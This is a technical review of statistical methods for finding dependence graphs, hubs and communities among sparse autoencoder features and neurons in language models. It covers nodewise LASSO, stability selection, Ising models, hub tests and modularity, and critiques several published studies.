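A correlation matrix has no inverse unless there are more tokens than features. Just above that limit, the inverse exists but is very noisy. For unrelated, well-behaved neurons, the standard deviation of a partial correlation is about 1/√(n − p), where n is the number of tokens and p the number of neurons, compared with 1/√n for an ordinary correlation. With 16,384 neurons and 20,000 tokens, the standard deviation is 0.017 for a partial correlation and 0.007 for an ordinary one. With 100,000 independent tokens, the values are 0.0035 and 0.0032, and the extra noise would be acceptable.

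Real tokens are not independent, though. In the extreme case where every feature stays constant within each of 10,000 documents, the matrix has no inverse, however long the documents are. Exact duplicate features also prevent inversion, as does analysing a strict TopK SAE with on/off values, since each feature then equals k minus the sum of the others.

The usual remedy is to assume that most partial correlations are zero. The graphical lasso does this by estimating the whole precision matrix with a penalty on the size of its entries, but for 131,000 features the matrix has 17 billion entries. In *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (2006), Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann proposed neighbourhood selection, also called nodewise LASSO, which needs less computation and runs one penalised regression per feature.

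1. Take feature j and predict its activation x_tj on each token t from the activations of all other features.
2. Choose the coefficients β that minimise

   (1/2n) Σ_t (x_tj − Σ_l β_l x_tl)² + λ Σ_l |β_l|.

The second term penalises every non-zero coefficient, so most end up at exactly zero. The features with non-zero coefficients are treated as the neighbours of j. After repeating this for every feature, the method keeps an edge between two features if each is a neighbour of the other. A looser rule keeps the edge if either one is.

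In the three-feature example, after rescaling, the regression for A gives C a coefficient of 0.705 − λ. The unexplained part of A then has a covariance with B of 0.497 − 0.705 × (0.705 − λ) = 0.705λ. B enters the regression only if this covariance exceeds λ. It never does, so LASSO correctly leaves out the edge between A and B.

LASSO fails on other arrangements of features even with unlimited data. Suppose A depends equally on two unrelated narrow features, and a broad feature fires whenever either of them does. LASSO links A to the broad feature instead of the two narrow ones, because one coefficient incurs a smaller penalty than two. When two features are nearly identical, it tends to keep the one that fits the sample slightly better, so a new sample can reverse the choice.

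Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010, addresses this sensitivity to the sample. It runs the regressions on many random halves of the data and keeps the edges that appear in at least a share π of the runs. If an average run selects q of m possible edges, the expected number of false edges is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)m),

for π above one half. With 10,000 edges per run, the 134 million pairs of the running example and a threshold of 60%, the limit is 3.7 false edges. The proof assumes that all false edges are equally likely to be selected and that the method does no worse than random guessing. Near-copies cause trouble here too. If LASSO alternates between two of them, each may appear in only half of the runs, and both can miss the threshold.

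### Dependence graphs over SAE features

In a preliminary experiment, one researcher applied nodewise LASSO to an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on layer 10 of Google's Gemma 2 27B. The text came from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. An average token had about 134 active features, so the mean firing rate was 0.001, as in the running example. The procedure had five steps:

1. Sample activations on random sequences, with 200 activation samples per feature.
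2. Correlate the features, convert the correlations to Fisher z-scores, apply Benjamini-Hochberg, and keep the strongest candidates for each feature.
3. Run LASSO for each feature on its candidates, and keep only edges found in both directions.
4. Repeat this for 30 resamples, each with a matched feature-wise shuffle.
5. Count how many resamples contain each edge, and compare the counts with those from the shuffles.

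| Resamples containing the edge | Edges in real data | Edges expected by chance | Estimated FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0 |
| At least 20 | 1,389 | 0 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 | 0 |

An edge's appearance in a single run is almost no evidence for it, but requiring a second appearance cuts the estimated false discovery rate from 96% to 3.5%. The researcher had set a 10% limit on this rate and kept the 57,047 edges that appeared at least twice.

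Two appearances out of 30 is far below the one half that the stability-selection bound requires, so the error estimate depends entirely on the shuffles. Each shuffle produced about 6,600 edges. If these were spread evenly over the 8.6 billion pairs, only about two edges would have appeared in more than one shuffle, but 1,981 did. Some features are evidently more prone to chance edges than others, and the FDR for their edges could be well above the average of 3.5%. A simple check would be to estimate the FDR separately for groups of features with similar firing rates.

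The 302 edges present in every resample connected 227 features. Most of the smallest groups consisted of duplicate features with very similar dictionary directions, and the researcher filtered them out. Other small groups had a clear grammatical theme, such as possessive pronouns, forms of "to be", or "which", "who" and "that" followed by verbs. The largest group had 98 features, and its parts were less coherent. Among the 302 edges, edge strength was only weakly related to the similarity of the two features' directions.

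The researcher describes the result as a proof of concept. SAE activations are not Gaussian, so the graph is not a true precision graph. It can only refine correlations that passed the screening. Stability under resampling of one dataset does not show that the features are faithful to the model. The method has several settings that need more thorough testing, and it used only one shuffle per resample. The researcher planned to remove some of these settings, try other datasets and extend the graphs across layers.

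*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, presented at ICML 2026, develops the same approach. It first screens using the features' support, the set of tokens on which each one fires, then applies nodewise LASSO and calibrates against a resampled null. The paper applies this method to GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma models, on FineWeb and on WMDP-bio, which covers biology with potential for misuse. The resulting graphs are sparse, modular and stable under resampling, and many neighbourhoods link features with related meanings. Only some of the structure appears on both datasets.

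Neither the similarity of decoder directions nor raw activation correlations explain the graphs well. The poor match with decoder directions shows that the graphs contain information a researcher could not get from the dictionary alone. The difference from the correlations is harder to interpret, because removing indirect associations should produce one, but so would errors in the regressions. The graphs' stability makes random errors unlikely, but systematic errors could persist even in stable graphs.

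Using two datasets is a clear advance, since structure found on both is less likely to be an artifact of one corpus. Structure found on only one may still reflect the test's sensitivity, because the test is unlikely to find an edge on web text for a feature that rarely fires there. Two separately estimated graphs can also differ just because an edge narrowly misses the threshold in one of them. *Data Shared Neighbourhood Selection for multi-condition network inference* (2026) addresses this by estimating both graphs together, and distinguishes edges present in only one from edges that change in strength. It applies the method to 71 proteins in people who later developed lung cancer and matched controls, so an SAE with thousands of features would need a much faster version.

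### Weaknesses of screening and shuffling

Screening candidates and fitting the regression on the same tokens favours chance associations. Even with no real associations, each feature in the running example shares two or more tokens with about 75 others. If the screening keeps the top 50 candidates, all of them will have at least 20 times the expected co-count, and LASSO is then fitted to the same tokens that made them look strong. Screening on one set of documents and fitting on another avoids this. If both steps use the same documents, the shuffled datasets have to go through the screening as well.

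Screening can also discard the features that explain an association. Suppose A and B each have a correlation of 0.15 with the same 20 features, which are uncorrelated with each other. These features can produce a correlation of 20 × 0.15² = 0.45 between A and B. B then ranks above all 20 on A's list of candidates. If screening removes those 20, LASSO cannot account for them and reports a direct edge between A and B.

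The feature-wise shuffle would not reveal the mistake, because it removes every association, direct or indirect, along with token totals and shared topics. Features A and B can be conditionally independent and still be correlated, as long as other features account for the correlation. An indirect link that LASSO fails to remove will therefore recur in the real data and almost never in the shuffles. The 3.5% in the preliminary experiment estimates the share of edges with no association at all, and the share with no *direct* association could be much higher.

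Resampling has the same limitation. An edge that appears in all 30 samples is unlikely to be sampling noise, but it could still come from something specific to FineWeb, such as a shared web template. The samples are also not independent if they share documents.

A better null would keep the indirect associations. In the three-feature example, the researcher can use C to define two strata, as with topics, and shuffle A's firings within each. The expected co-count of A and B is then 250, and the association disappears. With hundreds of other features, almost every combination of firings is unique, so the researcher has to instead model the probability that A fires given all features except B, and draw surrogate firings from that model.

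This works only as well as the model does. Pan, de Mathelin and Tansey (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Conditional Independence Tests*, warn that such tests often exceed their stated error rate, even with FDR control, when samples are small or the model is wrong. They also cite a proof that no test can have useful power against every possible form of conditional dependence. Their method generates artificial outcomes from the real data, so that it is known which variables have no direct effect, and searches for the outcomes on which the test performs worst. It then adjusts the real p-values to allow for that error. In their benchmarks this controlled the FDR with more power than existing corrections, but the guarantee holds only if the real relationship belongs to the class of outcomes searched. The computation required makes the method more suitable for a shortlist than for a whole dictionary.

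### Models for on/off data

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that Gaussian graph methods give inconsistent results on SAE activations, which are mostly zero and never negative. They use an Ising model, a standard model for on/off variables from physics. With s_a = 1 if feature a is active and −1 if it is silent, the probability of a pattern of activity is proportional to

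exp(Σ J_ab s_a s_b + Σ h_a s_a),

where the first sum runs over all pairs. The numbers h_a account for firing rates, and the coupling J_ab is zero exactly when a and b are conditionally independent given the other features.

Computing the probabilities exactly would require a sum over 2^p patterns. The usual workaround, described in *Transfer Learning in High-dimensional Ising Models* (2026), is to fit a logistic regression for each feature given all the others. This is nodewise LASSO with logistic regression in place of linear regression, and researchers could adopt it without changing the rest of the pipeline.

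To find features that jointly represent a continuous concept, such as temperature, Bhalla and Fel's group compared five measures of similarity on nine features, three each for colours, days of the week and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation probabilities separated the three concepts most clearly, while Pearson correlations and decoder similarity failed to. A conditional co-activation probability is the chance that one feature fires given that another does. It involves only two features, so its success suggests that accounting for the remaining features was not essential, though nine features is a small test.

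The theorem behind the couplings assumes that any pattern of activity can occur. A strict TopK SAE violates this, because it never produces patterns with more than k active features. The method still recovered groups in synthetic data from TopK SAEs at moderate sparsity, so the violation may not matter much in practice. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping features after training unreliable, because features that respond to several things blur the signal. They regard it as a workaround until better alternatives to SAEs exist.

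An Ising model fitted to single tokens also doesn't account for which document each token comes from. *Simulated Intervention on Cross-Sectional Nested Data* (2025) extends the model to nested data by fitting multilevel logistic regressions, which could give each document its own baseline. In *Learning Local Neighborhoods of Non-Gaussian Graphical Models*, Liaw, Morrison and colleagues (2025) offer a more flexible alternative that includes nodewise LASSO as a special case, but they demonstrate its scalability on a dataset with just over 150 variables.

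### Penalised regression across layers

The edges of a graph within one layer have no direction. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, use LASSO to predict the features of a later layer from those of an earlier one, so the edges follow the order of computation. Their method, CircuitLasso, records activations in one pass through the model and requires no interventions. On a benchmark of 16 synthetic circuits and one real task, it matched the structural accuracy of leading intervention-based methods with a fraction of the computation.

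That benchmark tested circuits of the model's own components. For SAE features, the evidence is a qualitative case study and a practical test in which the circuits helped a classifier generalise to new data. Yin and colleagues present the regression as a linear stand-in for the model's computation and do not claim to recover the causal effect of each edge. They argue that the penalty keeps the result conservative by filtering out weak dependencies, including those caused by omitted features. But a strong dependency caused by an omitted feature would survive the penalty, as would happen if C were left out of the three-feature example.

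## Detecting hubs

A feature's degree is its number of edges, and a hub is a feature with more edges than is plausible under the null model. Some features will always rank highest by degree, so detecting hubs requires estimating how high a degree could result from chance or from causes unrelated to the feature's role in the model being studied.

### The degrees that chance produces

The degree of each feature follows a binomial distribution if every pair is equally likely to become a false edge and pairs that share a feature are independent. Both conditions hold in the 16,384-feature example under a feature-wise shuffle. With a minimum co-count of four, the probability of a false edge is 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ per pair, which gives an average degree of 0.056. About 25 features would have two or more false edges, and in 37% of datasets at least one feature would have three, enough to look like a hub in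 a graph made entirely of noise.

A graph with 20,000 edges has an average degree of 2.4. If every pair of features were equally likely to have an edge, the best-connected feature would have a degree of 10 or 11, and only about 3% of graphs would have a feature with a degree of 13 or more. Most real co-activation graphs will have a higher maximum degree than this null model predicts, often for uninteresting reasons such as near-copies of features. In the earlier dictionary with eight identical copies of every feature, one chance coincidence between two groups of copies gives eight false edges to each of 16 features.

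### Frequent features collect more edges

Differences in firing rate are a bigger problem, because they affect which real associations a test can detect. Suppose two features each fire on 100 of the 100,000 tokens, and fire together five times as often as chance predicts. Their expected co-count is 0.5 instead of 0.1, and they reach a co-count of four with probability 0.002. If one of them is replaced by a feature that fires on 10,000 tokens, the same fivefold excess gives an expected co-count of 50 instead of 10. A co-count of 27 is as significant for this pair as four is for the first, and this pair almost always reaches it.

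If the rare feature and the frequent one each had 200 such associations with features that fire 100 times, the graph would show all 200 for the frequent feature and an average of 0.35 for the rare one. Sorting features by degree would then amount to sorting them by firing rate.

Anything the null model leaves out also tends to produce more false edges for frequent features. In the earlier case where 10% of the tokens account for half of all firings, the rare features average 2.7 false edges each under the feature-wise null. A feature with 10,000 firings, half of them on the busy tokens, has an expected co-count of about 28 with every rare feature, just above the 27 needed for an edge. It would have edges to about 10,000 features without any particular connection to them.

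### Screening by correlation and degree

Hero and Rajaratnam (2011), in *Hub Discovery in Partial Correlation Graphical Models*, developed a formal test for hubs. The user chooses a minimum correlation ρ and a minimum degree δ, and any variable that correlates at ρ or more, in absolute value, with at least δ others counts as a hub. Write P₀ for the probability that two unrelated variables pass the correlation threshold. The expected number of false hubs among p variables is then about

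Λ = p × C(p − 1, δ) × P₀^δ,

as long as false hubs are rare. There are p candidates for the hub and C(p − 1, δ) ways to choose its δ partners, and all δ correlations have to pass. The number of such groups is close to Poisson, so the probability of at least one false hub is 1 − e^(−Λ). For δ = 1 the exponent is halved, because each edge gives a degree to two variables at once.

They checked the theory on one simulated dataset of pure noise, with 24,481 variables, 266 samples and a threshold of 0.26, using partial correlations.

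| Minimum degree | Predicted false hubs | Actual false hubs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,531 | 8,492 |
| 2 | 1,697 | 1,635 |
| 3 | 234 | 229 |
| 4 | 24 | 28 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |

The predictions are the same as those of a binomial degree distribution with a mean of 0.43.

The number of false hubs rises steeply as the correlation threshold falls. Hero and Rajaratnam (2015), in *Foundational principles for large scale inference*, give the critical correlation at which this happens for a minimum degree of one:

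ρ_c = √(1 − (a(p − 1))^(−2/(n − 4))), with a = Γ((n − 1)/2) / (√π Γ((n − 2)/2)),

where n is the number of samples and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For the simulated dataset it is 0.296. They write that there will be few false positives above this value, but "few" is relative. By the same theory, about 500 of the 24,481 noise variables would still have a false edge at 0.296, and only two or three would at 0.35. The critical correlation is better treated as a lower limit for the threshold than as a recommended setting.

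The 2011 study used a threshold of 0.35 on data from breast cancer patients with the same dimensions as the simulation, and the genes' degrees ranged up to 58. Each gene also gets a p-value at every degree δ, based on its correlation with its δ-th strongest partner. These p-values distinguish genes that stand out only through one or two very strong partners from those that remain significant at every degree. They account for the search over all variables, and the test is less strict for a feature chosen in advance. *Quickest Hub Discovery in Correlation Graphs* (2017) proves that the degree of a single variable also converges to a Poisson distribution. In the 16,384-feature example, the probability of three or more false edges is about 0.00003 for one feature chosen in advance, compared with 0.37 for the best-connected feature.

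The theory assumes independent samples, an elliptical distribution (a family that includes the normal and Student's t) and variables that are each truly correlated with only a few others. It also treats the number of samples as fixed while the number of variables grows. Firouzi and colleagues extend the formula to stationary Gaussian time series, but SAE features fit neither version well. In the running example, the threshold ρ_c is 0.017. Rare features exceed it by firing together on just two tokens, so it fails in the same way as the formula for the largest correlation. The counting argument still works for features with equal firing rates if P₀ comes from the exact test.

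When variables outnumber samples, the correlation matrix has no inverse, so Hero and Rajaratnam's version for partial correlations uses the pseudo-inverse instead. *Large Scale Partial Correlation Screening with Uncertainty Quantification* (Neo, Radchenko and Rajaratnam, 2025) shows that the resulting partial correlations can be very close to ordinary correlations and can miss groups of strong signals. The edges of a hub found this way may therefore come from indirect associations. The paper proposes a replacement, PARSEC, which runs a separate regression for each variable and gives exact p-values for individual pairs. Its theory is for small samples, so it suits neurons recorded on a single text better than SAE features recorded on 100,000 tokens.

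### Hubs that come from geometry

Some graphs use no test and link each feature to its k nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, either between activation records or between dictionary directions. Every feature then has k outgoing links, but the number of incoming links can vary greatly. In 2010 Miloš Radovanović, Alexandros Nanopoulos and Mirjana Ivanović described hubness, an effect in high-dimensional data where a few points become neighbours of very many others while many points are neighbours of none. The hubs tend to lie near the mean of the data.

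Hubness arises because random differences in similarity shrink as the number of dimensions grows. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions varies around zero by about 1/√d, or 0.02 for the 2,304 dimensions of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Suppose the directions of 16,384 features each have a component of 0.3 along one common direction and are otherwise random. If each feature has a list of its k = 10 nearest neighbours, an average feature appears on ten lists. A feature with a component of 0.4 has a cosine with the others that is about 0.03 higher on average, and it appears on about 700 lists.

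Subtracting the average direction before computing cosines removes this advantage. For activation records, the Pearson correlation already subtracts each feature's mean, but tokens that activate many features still create another common direction. Keeping only mutual links also helps, because it limits each feature to at most k links.

### Claims of scale-free structure

Researchers often describe networks with prominent hubs as scale-free, meaning that the share of nodes with degree k falls as a power law, k^(−α). The usual evidence is a roughly straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes, but other skewed distributions also look straight over a limited range. Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman proposed a proper test in 2009:

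1. For each possible minimum degree, fit α by maximum likelihood to the degrees at or above it.
2. Keep the minimum for which the fitted and observed distributions are closest.
3. Generate artificial datasets from the fitted model, refit each one, and reject the power law if fewer than about 10% of them fit worse than the real data.
4. Compare the fit with alternatives such as log-normal and exponential distributions.

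In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) set each of 4,065 SAE features in layer 5 of Geneformer to zero and recorded which features in three later layers changed. The edges represent the effects of these interventions rather than co-activation. Features had an average of 343 edges, a median of 284 and a maximum of 2,138. Kendiukhov calls this heavy-tailed distribution "reminiscent of scale-free network architectures" and suggests that the hubs may be computational bottlenecks.

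The published counts give little support to the comparison with a power law. An exponential distribution with the same mean has a much thinner tail than a power law, yet even it would put about 220 features above 1,000 edges, and the study found 72. The tail by itself is less clear. The count falls by a factor of 10.5, from 759 features above 500 edges to 72 above 1,000. A power law with that drop would leave about seven features above 2,000 edges and an exponential would leave fewer than one, while the actual count is two. The graph does have some unusually well-connected features, but telling whether its tail follows a power law would require the full test.

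In a co-activation graph, if degree rises with firing rate and firing rates follow a power law, the degrees can follow one too. Firing rates could therefore explain the degree distribution even in a graph that passes all four steps.

### Hub neurons in language models

*Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim about hubs in language models. The study built a separate graph for each text of 256 to 1,024 tokens by running the text through a model and computing the Pearson correlation between every two neurons in a layer. Layers had between 768 and 5,120 neurons.

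A small network trained on the graphs predicted perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text, with an R² of about 0.9 for three models. Predictions from the activations themselves reached about 0.4. However, some of the predictive power could come from differences in text length alone. Shorter texts give noisier correlations, and perplexity may also depend on length because later tokens have more context.

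Zheng and colleagues averaged the graphs of two Qwen2.5 models over many texts and took the 50 neurons with the highest degree as hubs. Nearly 40 of them were also hubs in every individual text. (The texts came from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, according to the main text, but from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, according to the figure caption.) The team then set 1% of the neurons in a middle layer to zero and tested five models on MMLU. Disabling random neurons reduced accuracy by less than 1%. Disabling the neurons with the highest activation reduced it by at least 20%, and disabling the hubs reduced it by 45.4% for the smallest model, rising to 69.8% for the largest.

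A graph built from a single text is noisy. Even if the tokens were independent, the correlation between two unrelated neurons over 1,024 tokens would have a standard deviation of 0.031. The largest of the 13 million correlations among 5,120 such neurons would be about 0.18, by the earlier formula for the maximum. With 256 tokens, the standard deviation would be 0.063 and the maximum about 0.37. Dependence between neighbouring tokens would raise both further.

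But noise cannot explain the results, because it would produce a different set of hubs for each text. In the smaller of the two averaged models, which has 896 neurons per layer, a given neuron would be in the top 50 by chance with a probability of 5.6% for one text and about 3 × 10⁻¹³ for ten texts in a row. If the ranking were noise, disabling the top 1% of neurons would also do no more damage than disabling random ones.

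High-variance coordinates are a more serious alternative. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction can dominate a layer's variance, including in a Qwen2.5 model. If a share s_i of neuron i's variance comes from this direction and neurons are otherwise unrelated, the correlation between neurons i and j is √(s_i s_j) or −√(s_i s_j). The neurons with the largest shares then have the strongest correlations with all the others, in every text. One extreme token is enough to produce such shares. If a neuron's value on one token is 100 times its usual standard deviation, that token accounts for 91% of the neuron's variance over 1,024 tokens.

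The same coordinates could explain the loss of accuracy. Setting a neuron to zero does the most damage when its normal values are far from zero, and removing a few very large values could disrupt the whole layer. The size of the losses is consistent with a general breakdown. If the losses are relative to each model's original accuracy, models that started at 46% to 83% would show these losses after falling to 25%, the score for guessing among four options. The larger models would then have lost more only because they started with higher accuracy.

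The comparison with highly active neurons addresses part of this objection, since disabling the hubs did more damage. But a neuron with a large constant value has high activation and no variance, so this comparison doesn't control for variance. A better control would disable neurons matched to the hubs on variance and on their share of the dominant direction. Replacing the hubs' values with their averages instead of zero would also show whether the model depends on the hubs' changing activity or just their usual level.

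The definition of a hub in this study is also unclear. Zheng and colleagues define hubs as the neurons with the highest degree but give no formula or threshold for degree. Their graphs contain a positive or negative correlation for every pair of neurons, so degree could mean the sum of the correlations, the sum of their absolute values, or the number above some cut-off. A neuron with strong positive correlations to half of the layer and equally strong negative ones to the other half would have a degree near zero by the first measure but rank near the top by the other two.

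Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, found recurring groups of neurons, but mainly in their smallest model, GPT-2. They used independent component analysis to extract ten template groups from 100 texts of each of four kinds, then looked for similar groups in 100 further texts of each kind. Two groups matched if their overlap exceeded 20% of their combined membership. GPT-2 had 2,716 matches, Qwen2.5-3B had 648 and ChatGLM3-6B had 19. Two random groups that each contain 2% of the neurons would overlap by about 1%, so the matches in GPT-2 are well beyond chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that ten components are too few for larger models, which is possible, but these counts don't test it. Masking certain groups with less than 2% of the neurons significantly impaired performance, but high-variance neurons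 could again explain this.

### Frequent features can be meaningful

Despite these biases, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) gives good reasons not to delete very frequent features before building a graph. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues took the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B and removed the subspace spanned by one SAE's dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. A new SAE trained on what was left learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of other features, dense features appeared as before. The dense features therefore reflect something in the model's activations rather than an accident of SAE training.

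Many of these features also have a recognisable function. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, and others distinguish nouns, verbs and other content words from the rest. Near the end of the model, some promote words that begin with a particular letter, and a few regulate how confident the prediction is. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features and suspect that some are just noisy mixtures of rarer ones.

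A meaningful feature can still be an uninteresting hub. A feature that tracks position will fire together with every feature that fires mostly near the start of a text, and these edges reflect little beyond that shared dependence on position. Dense features also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, representing the two ends of one line. If each end is active on 40% of tokens and they never fire together, their phi is −0.67. A feature positively associated with one end will often be negatively associated with the other, so a single line in the model's activations can appear in the graph as two hubs.

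### A procedure for finding hubs

1. **Clean up the features.** Leave out the first token of each text, merge near-copies, and treat each pair of opposite features as one. Very rare features may have to go too. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* discards those active on fewer than 20 of 500,000 samples, because their conditional probabilities are unreliable. A cut-off like this does not equalise power among the features that remain.

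2. **Compare each feature with itself in surrogate data.** The surrogates should keep its firing total, and also token totals and runs of activity as far as possible. Build a graph from each surrogate with the same test and threshold as for the real data. In the busy-token case, surrogates that keep both margins would also give the frequent feature about 10,000 edges, which would expose it as a false hub.

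3. **Compare it with features of similar firing rate.** Surrogates contain no real associations, so in a graph with many real edges most features will beat them. To find the exceptional ones, sort the features into bands by firing total, and calculate the share of pairs with an edge for each combination of bands. A feature's expected degree is the sum of these shares over all its possible partners. This comparison would hide a real tendency of frequent features to have more associations, so it is worth reporting the raw degree as well.

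4. **Equalise power.** Choose an excess worth detecting, and count only pairs for which the test would usually detect it. With a fivefold excess and the significance threshold used above, a pair needs an expected co-count of about four for a power of 80%. The adjusted degree is the share of a feature's eligible partners with which it has an edge. Two features with firing rates of 0.001 become eligible only at about 4 million tokens, so with 100,000 tokens most rare features can't be ranked at all. Repeating the count at several thresholds shows whether a hub depends on one particular cut-off.

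5. **Replicate on new documents.** Two random lists of 50 features out of 16,384 would share 0.15 features on average, so even two shared hubs are more than chance would usually produce. The lists should use the adjusted degree, because firing rates replicate too, and a hub that is only a frequent feature will return on any similar text.

6. **Replicate in another SAE, without insisting on a one-to-one match.** A hub in one dictionary may correspond to several features in the next. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measures how well graphs of the contributions between features carry over to an SAE trained from a different random starting point. Matching single features reproduced 22% of the original graph, measured by its squared entries, while representing each feature as a mixture of several reproduced 57%. For the part of the graph that covers only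 the selected features, the score was 85% with all features of the second SAE available and 47% with only those that had passed its own selection. Much of the disagreement thus came from which features made the cut, so degrees are best compared over the whole dictionary rather than between two short lists of hubs.

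## Testing clusters of co-active features

A community is a group of features with more links to each other than to the rest. Searching for communities is even more prone to false findings than searching for hubs, because there are so many possible groups. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose ten features out of 16,384. Even if no two features are related, some of those groups will fire together far more than the average group, and a good algorithm will find them.

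### Modularity and the Leiden algorithm

Most community detection maximises a score called modularity. It compares the share of edges that lie inside communities with the share expected if the edges fell at random while every feature kept its degree, a null known as the configuration model. For a graph with m edges,

Q = Σ_c [L_c/m − (K_c/2m)²],

where L_c is the number of edges inside community c and K_c is the sum of its members' degrees. Take two triangles joined by one edge. The graph has 7 edges, and each triangle has 3 internal edges and a total degree of 7, so treating the triangles as communities gives Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) = 0.357. Putting all six points in one community gives 0.

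No practical method can check every partition of a large graph. The Leiden algorithm, which Vincent Traag, Ludo Waltman and Nees Jan van Eck published in 2019, searches as follows:

1. Start with every feature in its own community, and move features one at a time into whichever neighbouring community raises the score most, until no move helps.
2. Inside each community, start again from single features and merge them into well-connected subgroups.
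3. Treat each subgroup as a single point and repeat both steps on the smaller graph, until nothing changes.

The older Louvain algorithm lacks the second step and can return communities whose parts are not connected. The results of both algorithms depend on the random order of the moves, and neither is certain to find the best partition. Balcells and colleagues ran both on graphs that link features across the layers of GPT-2-small. The simple communities were often chains with one feature per layer, all active on nearly the same tokens. Some other communities led from a general feature, such as one for "special" in several contexts, to a narrower one for "Special" in the title of a law enforcement official.

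Maximizing modularity (Q) tends to merge small communities. In a graph with m edges, merging two communities that share a single edge raises Q whenever the product of their total degrees is below 2m. With 20,000 edges, that happens if both totals are under 200. If two groups of 14 features each have every internal edge and one chance edge joins them, each group's total degree is 183, so merging them raises Q.

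The Constant Potts Model avoids this by replacing the degree-based expectation with a fixed number γ, called the resolution. Merging two groups improves the score only if the average edge weight between them, counting missing edges as zero, exceeds γ. The researcher has to choose γ, and different values give different communities.

### Communities in random graphs

In 2004 Roger Guimerà, Marta Sales-Pardo and Luís Amaral showed that random graphs can have high modularity. Some regions of a graph are denser than others by chance, and an algorithm that maximizes modularity groups the nodes in those regions into clusters. The configuration model gives the expected number of edges within clusters for a partition chosen in advance, so it doesn't account for choosing the best partition after seeing the edges.

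A graph with no community structure can still have high modularity. If 20,000 edges are placed at random among the 16,384 features, about 14,500 features form one connected piece, and a tree of about 14,500 edges connects them. Cutting this tree into 100 parts of similar size breaks only 99 of its edges, so at least 72% of all edges in the graph lie inside the parts. The expected share is one or two per cent, which makes the modularity at least about 0.7. By a popular rule of thumb, anything above 0.3 is evidence of communities.

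Dense random graphs have lower modularity, roughly one over the square root of the average degree. The Geneformer graph for layer 0 has an average degree of 194, so a random graph of that density would have a modularity of about 0.07. A modularity of 0.3 would therefore be strong evidence against random edges in that graph, but it would not be evidence against them in the sparse graph.

Significant edges do not guarantee sensible communities either. The LASSO graph described earlier, from *preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, contained only edges that recurred across resamples. Community detection on its largest connected group still returned catch-all clusters that mixed technical jargon, legal language, code and formal names. Many of the other communities contained a feature that did not fit the theme.

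### Why correlation matrices need a different null

Modularity can also be applied to the correlation matrix itself, without an edge threshold, by using correlations as edge weights. The degree of feature i is then s_i, the sum of its correlations with all features, including itself, and the configuration model gives an expected correlation of s_i s_j / Σs between features i and j.

This can hide a group completely. Suppose 8,000 of the 16,384 features have a correlation of 0.3 with each other and the rest are uncorrelated with every other feature. Counting each feature's correlation of 1 with itself, the total is 1 + 7,999 × 0.3, or about 2,401, for each of the 8,000 and 1 for each of the others. These totals sum to about 19.2 million, so the null's expected correlation between two members of the group is 2,401² / 19.2 million = 0.30. This matches their actual correlation, which leaves no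 excess to detect. That might be reasonable in a social network, where people without any links carry little information about the others, but in a correlation matrix the 8,384 unrelated features are the evidence that the group is special.

The configuration model also does not account for the constraints that correlations place on one another. If feature B has a correlation of 0.9 with both A and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. Triangles of strong correlations are therefore common even without any larger structure, and a null model that rewires edges independently produces too few of them.

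In 2015, Mel MacMahon and Diego Garlaschelli proposed an alternative whose null comes from random matrices. It splits the correlation matrix into a part built from the eigenvalues inside the Marchenko-Pastur range, a part for the shared mode, and a remainder C^g. The modularity of a partition is proportional to the sum of C^g_ij over all pairs in the same community. In the example above, the large group has an eigenvalue of about 2,400 and can still be detected, unless the researcher mistakes it for the shared mode and removes it.

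For rare SAE features, surrogates are again needed to set the edge of the eigenvalue range. The method also discards a small group as noise if it produces no eigenvalue outside that range, as in the earlier example of ten neurons with a mutual correlation of 0.03.

### Number, strength and stability

Surrogate data for testing communities should again go through the whole pipeline, which now includes the community-detection algorithm and the choice of resolution. Shuffling the data is better than rewiring the finished graph. In the earlier example, where A and B are related only through C, all three pairs have edges. Rewiring would break up most such triangles, so rejecting that null would show only that indirect associations exist.

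The edge threshold for the surrogate graphs depends on the claim being tested. Applying the real data's significance threshold to a feature-wise shuffle of the running example leaves about 460 edges, each between features that share four or more tokens. Almost any real graph will have more communities than this shuffled graph, so the comparison only tests whether the features are associated at all. To test whether the associations form *groups*, each surrogate graph should have as many edges as the real one. The 20,000 strongest pairs in a shuffled dataset are almost exactly the pairs with three or more shared tokens, and they form a random graph with a modularity of at least 0.7.

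The number of communities is the weakest statistic to compare. A random graph can easily have more communities than a structured one, and the count depends heavily on the resolution parameter and the minimum community size. Modularity is better, as long as the algorithm runs as many times on each surrogate as on the real data and the best scores are compared. A single community should be compared with the strongest community of similar size in each surrogate, because the algorithm found it by searching for strong communities.

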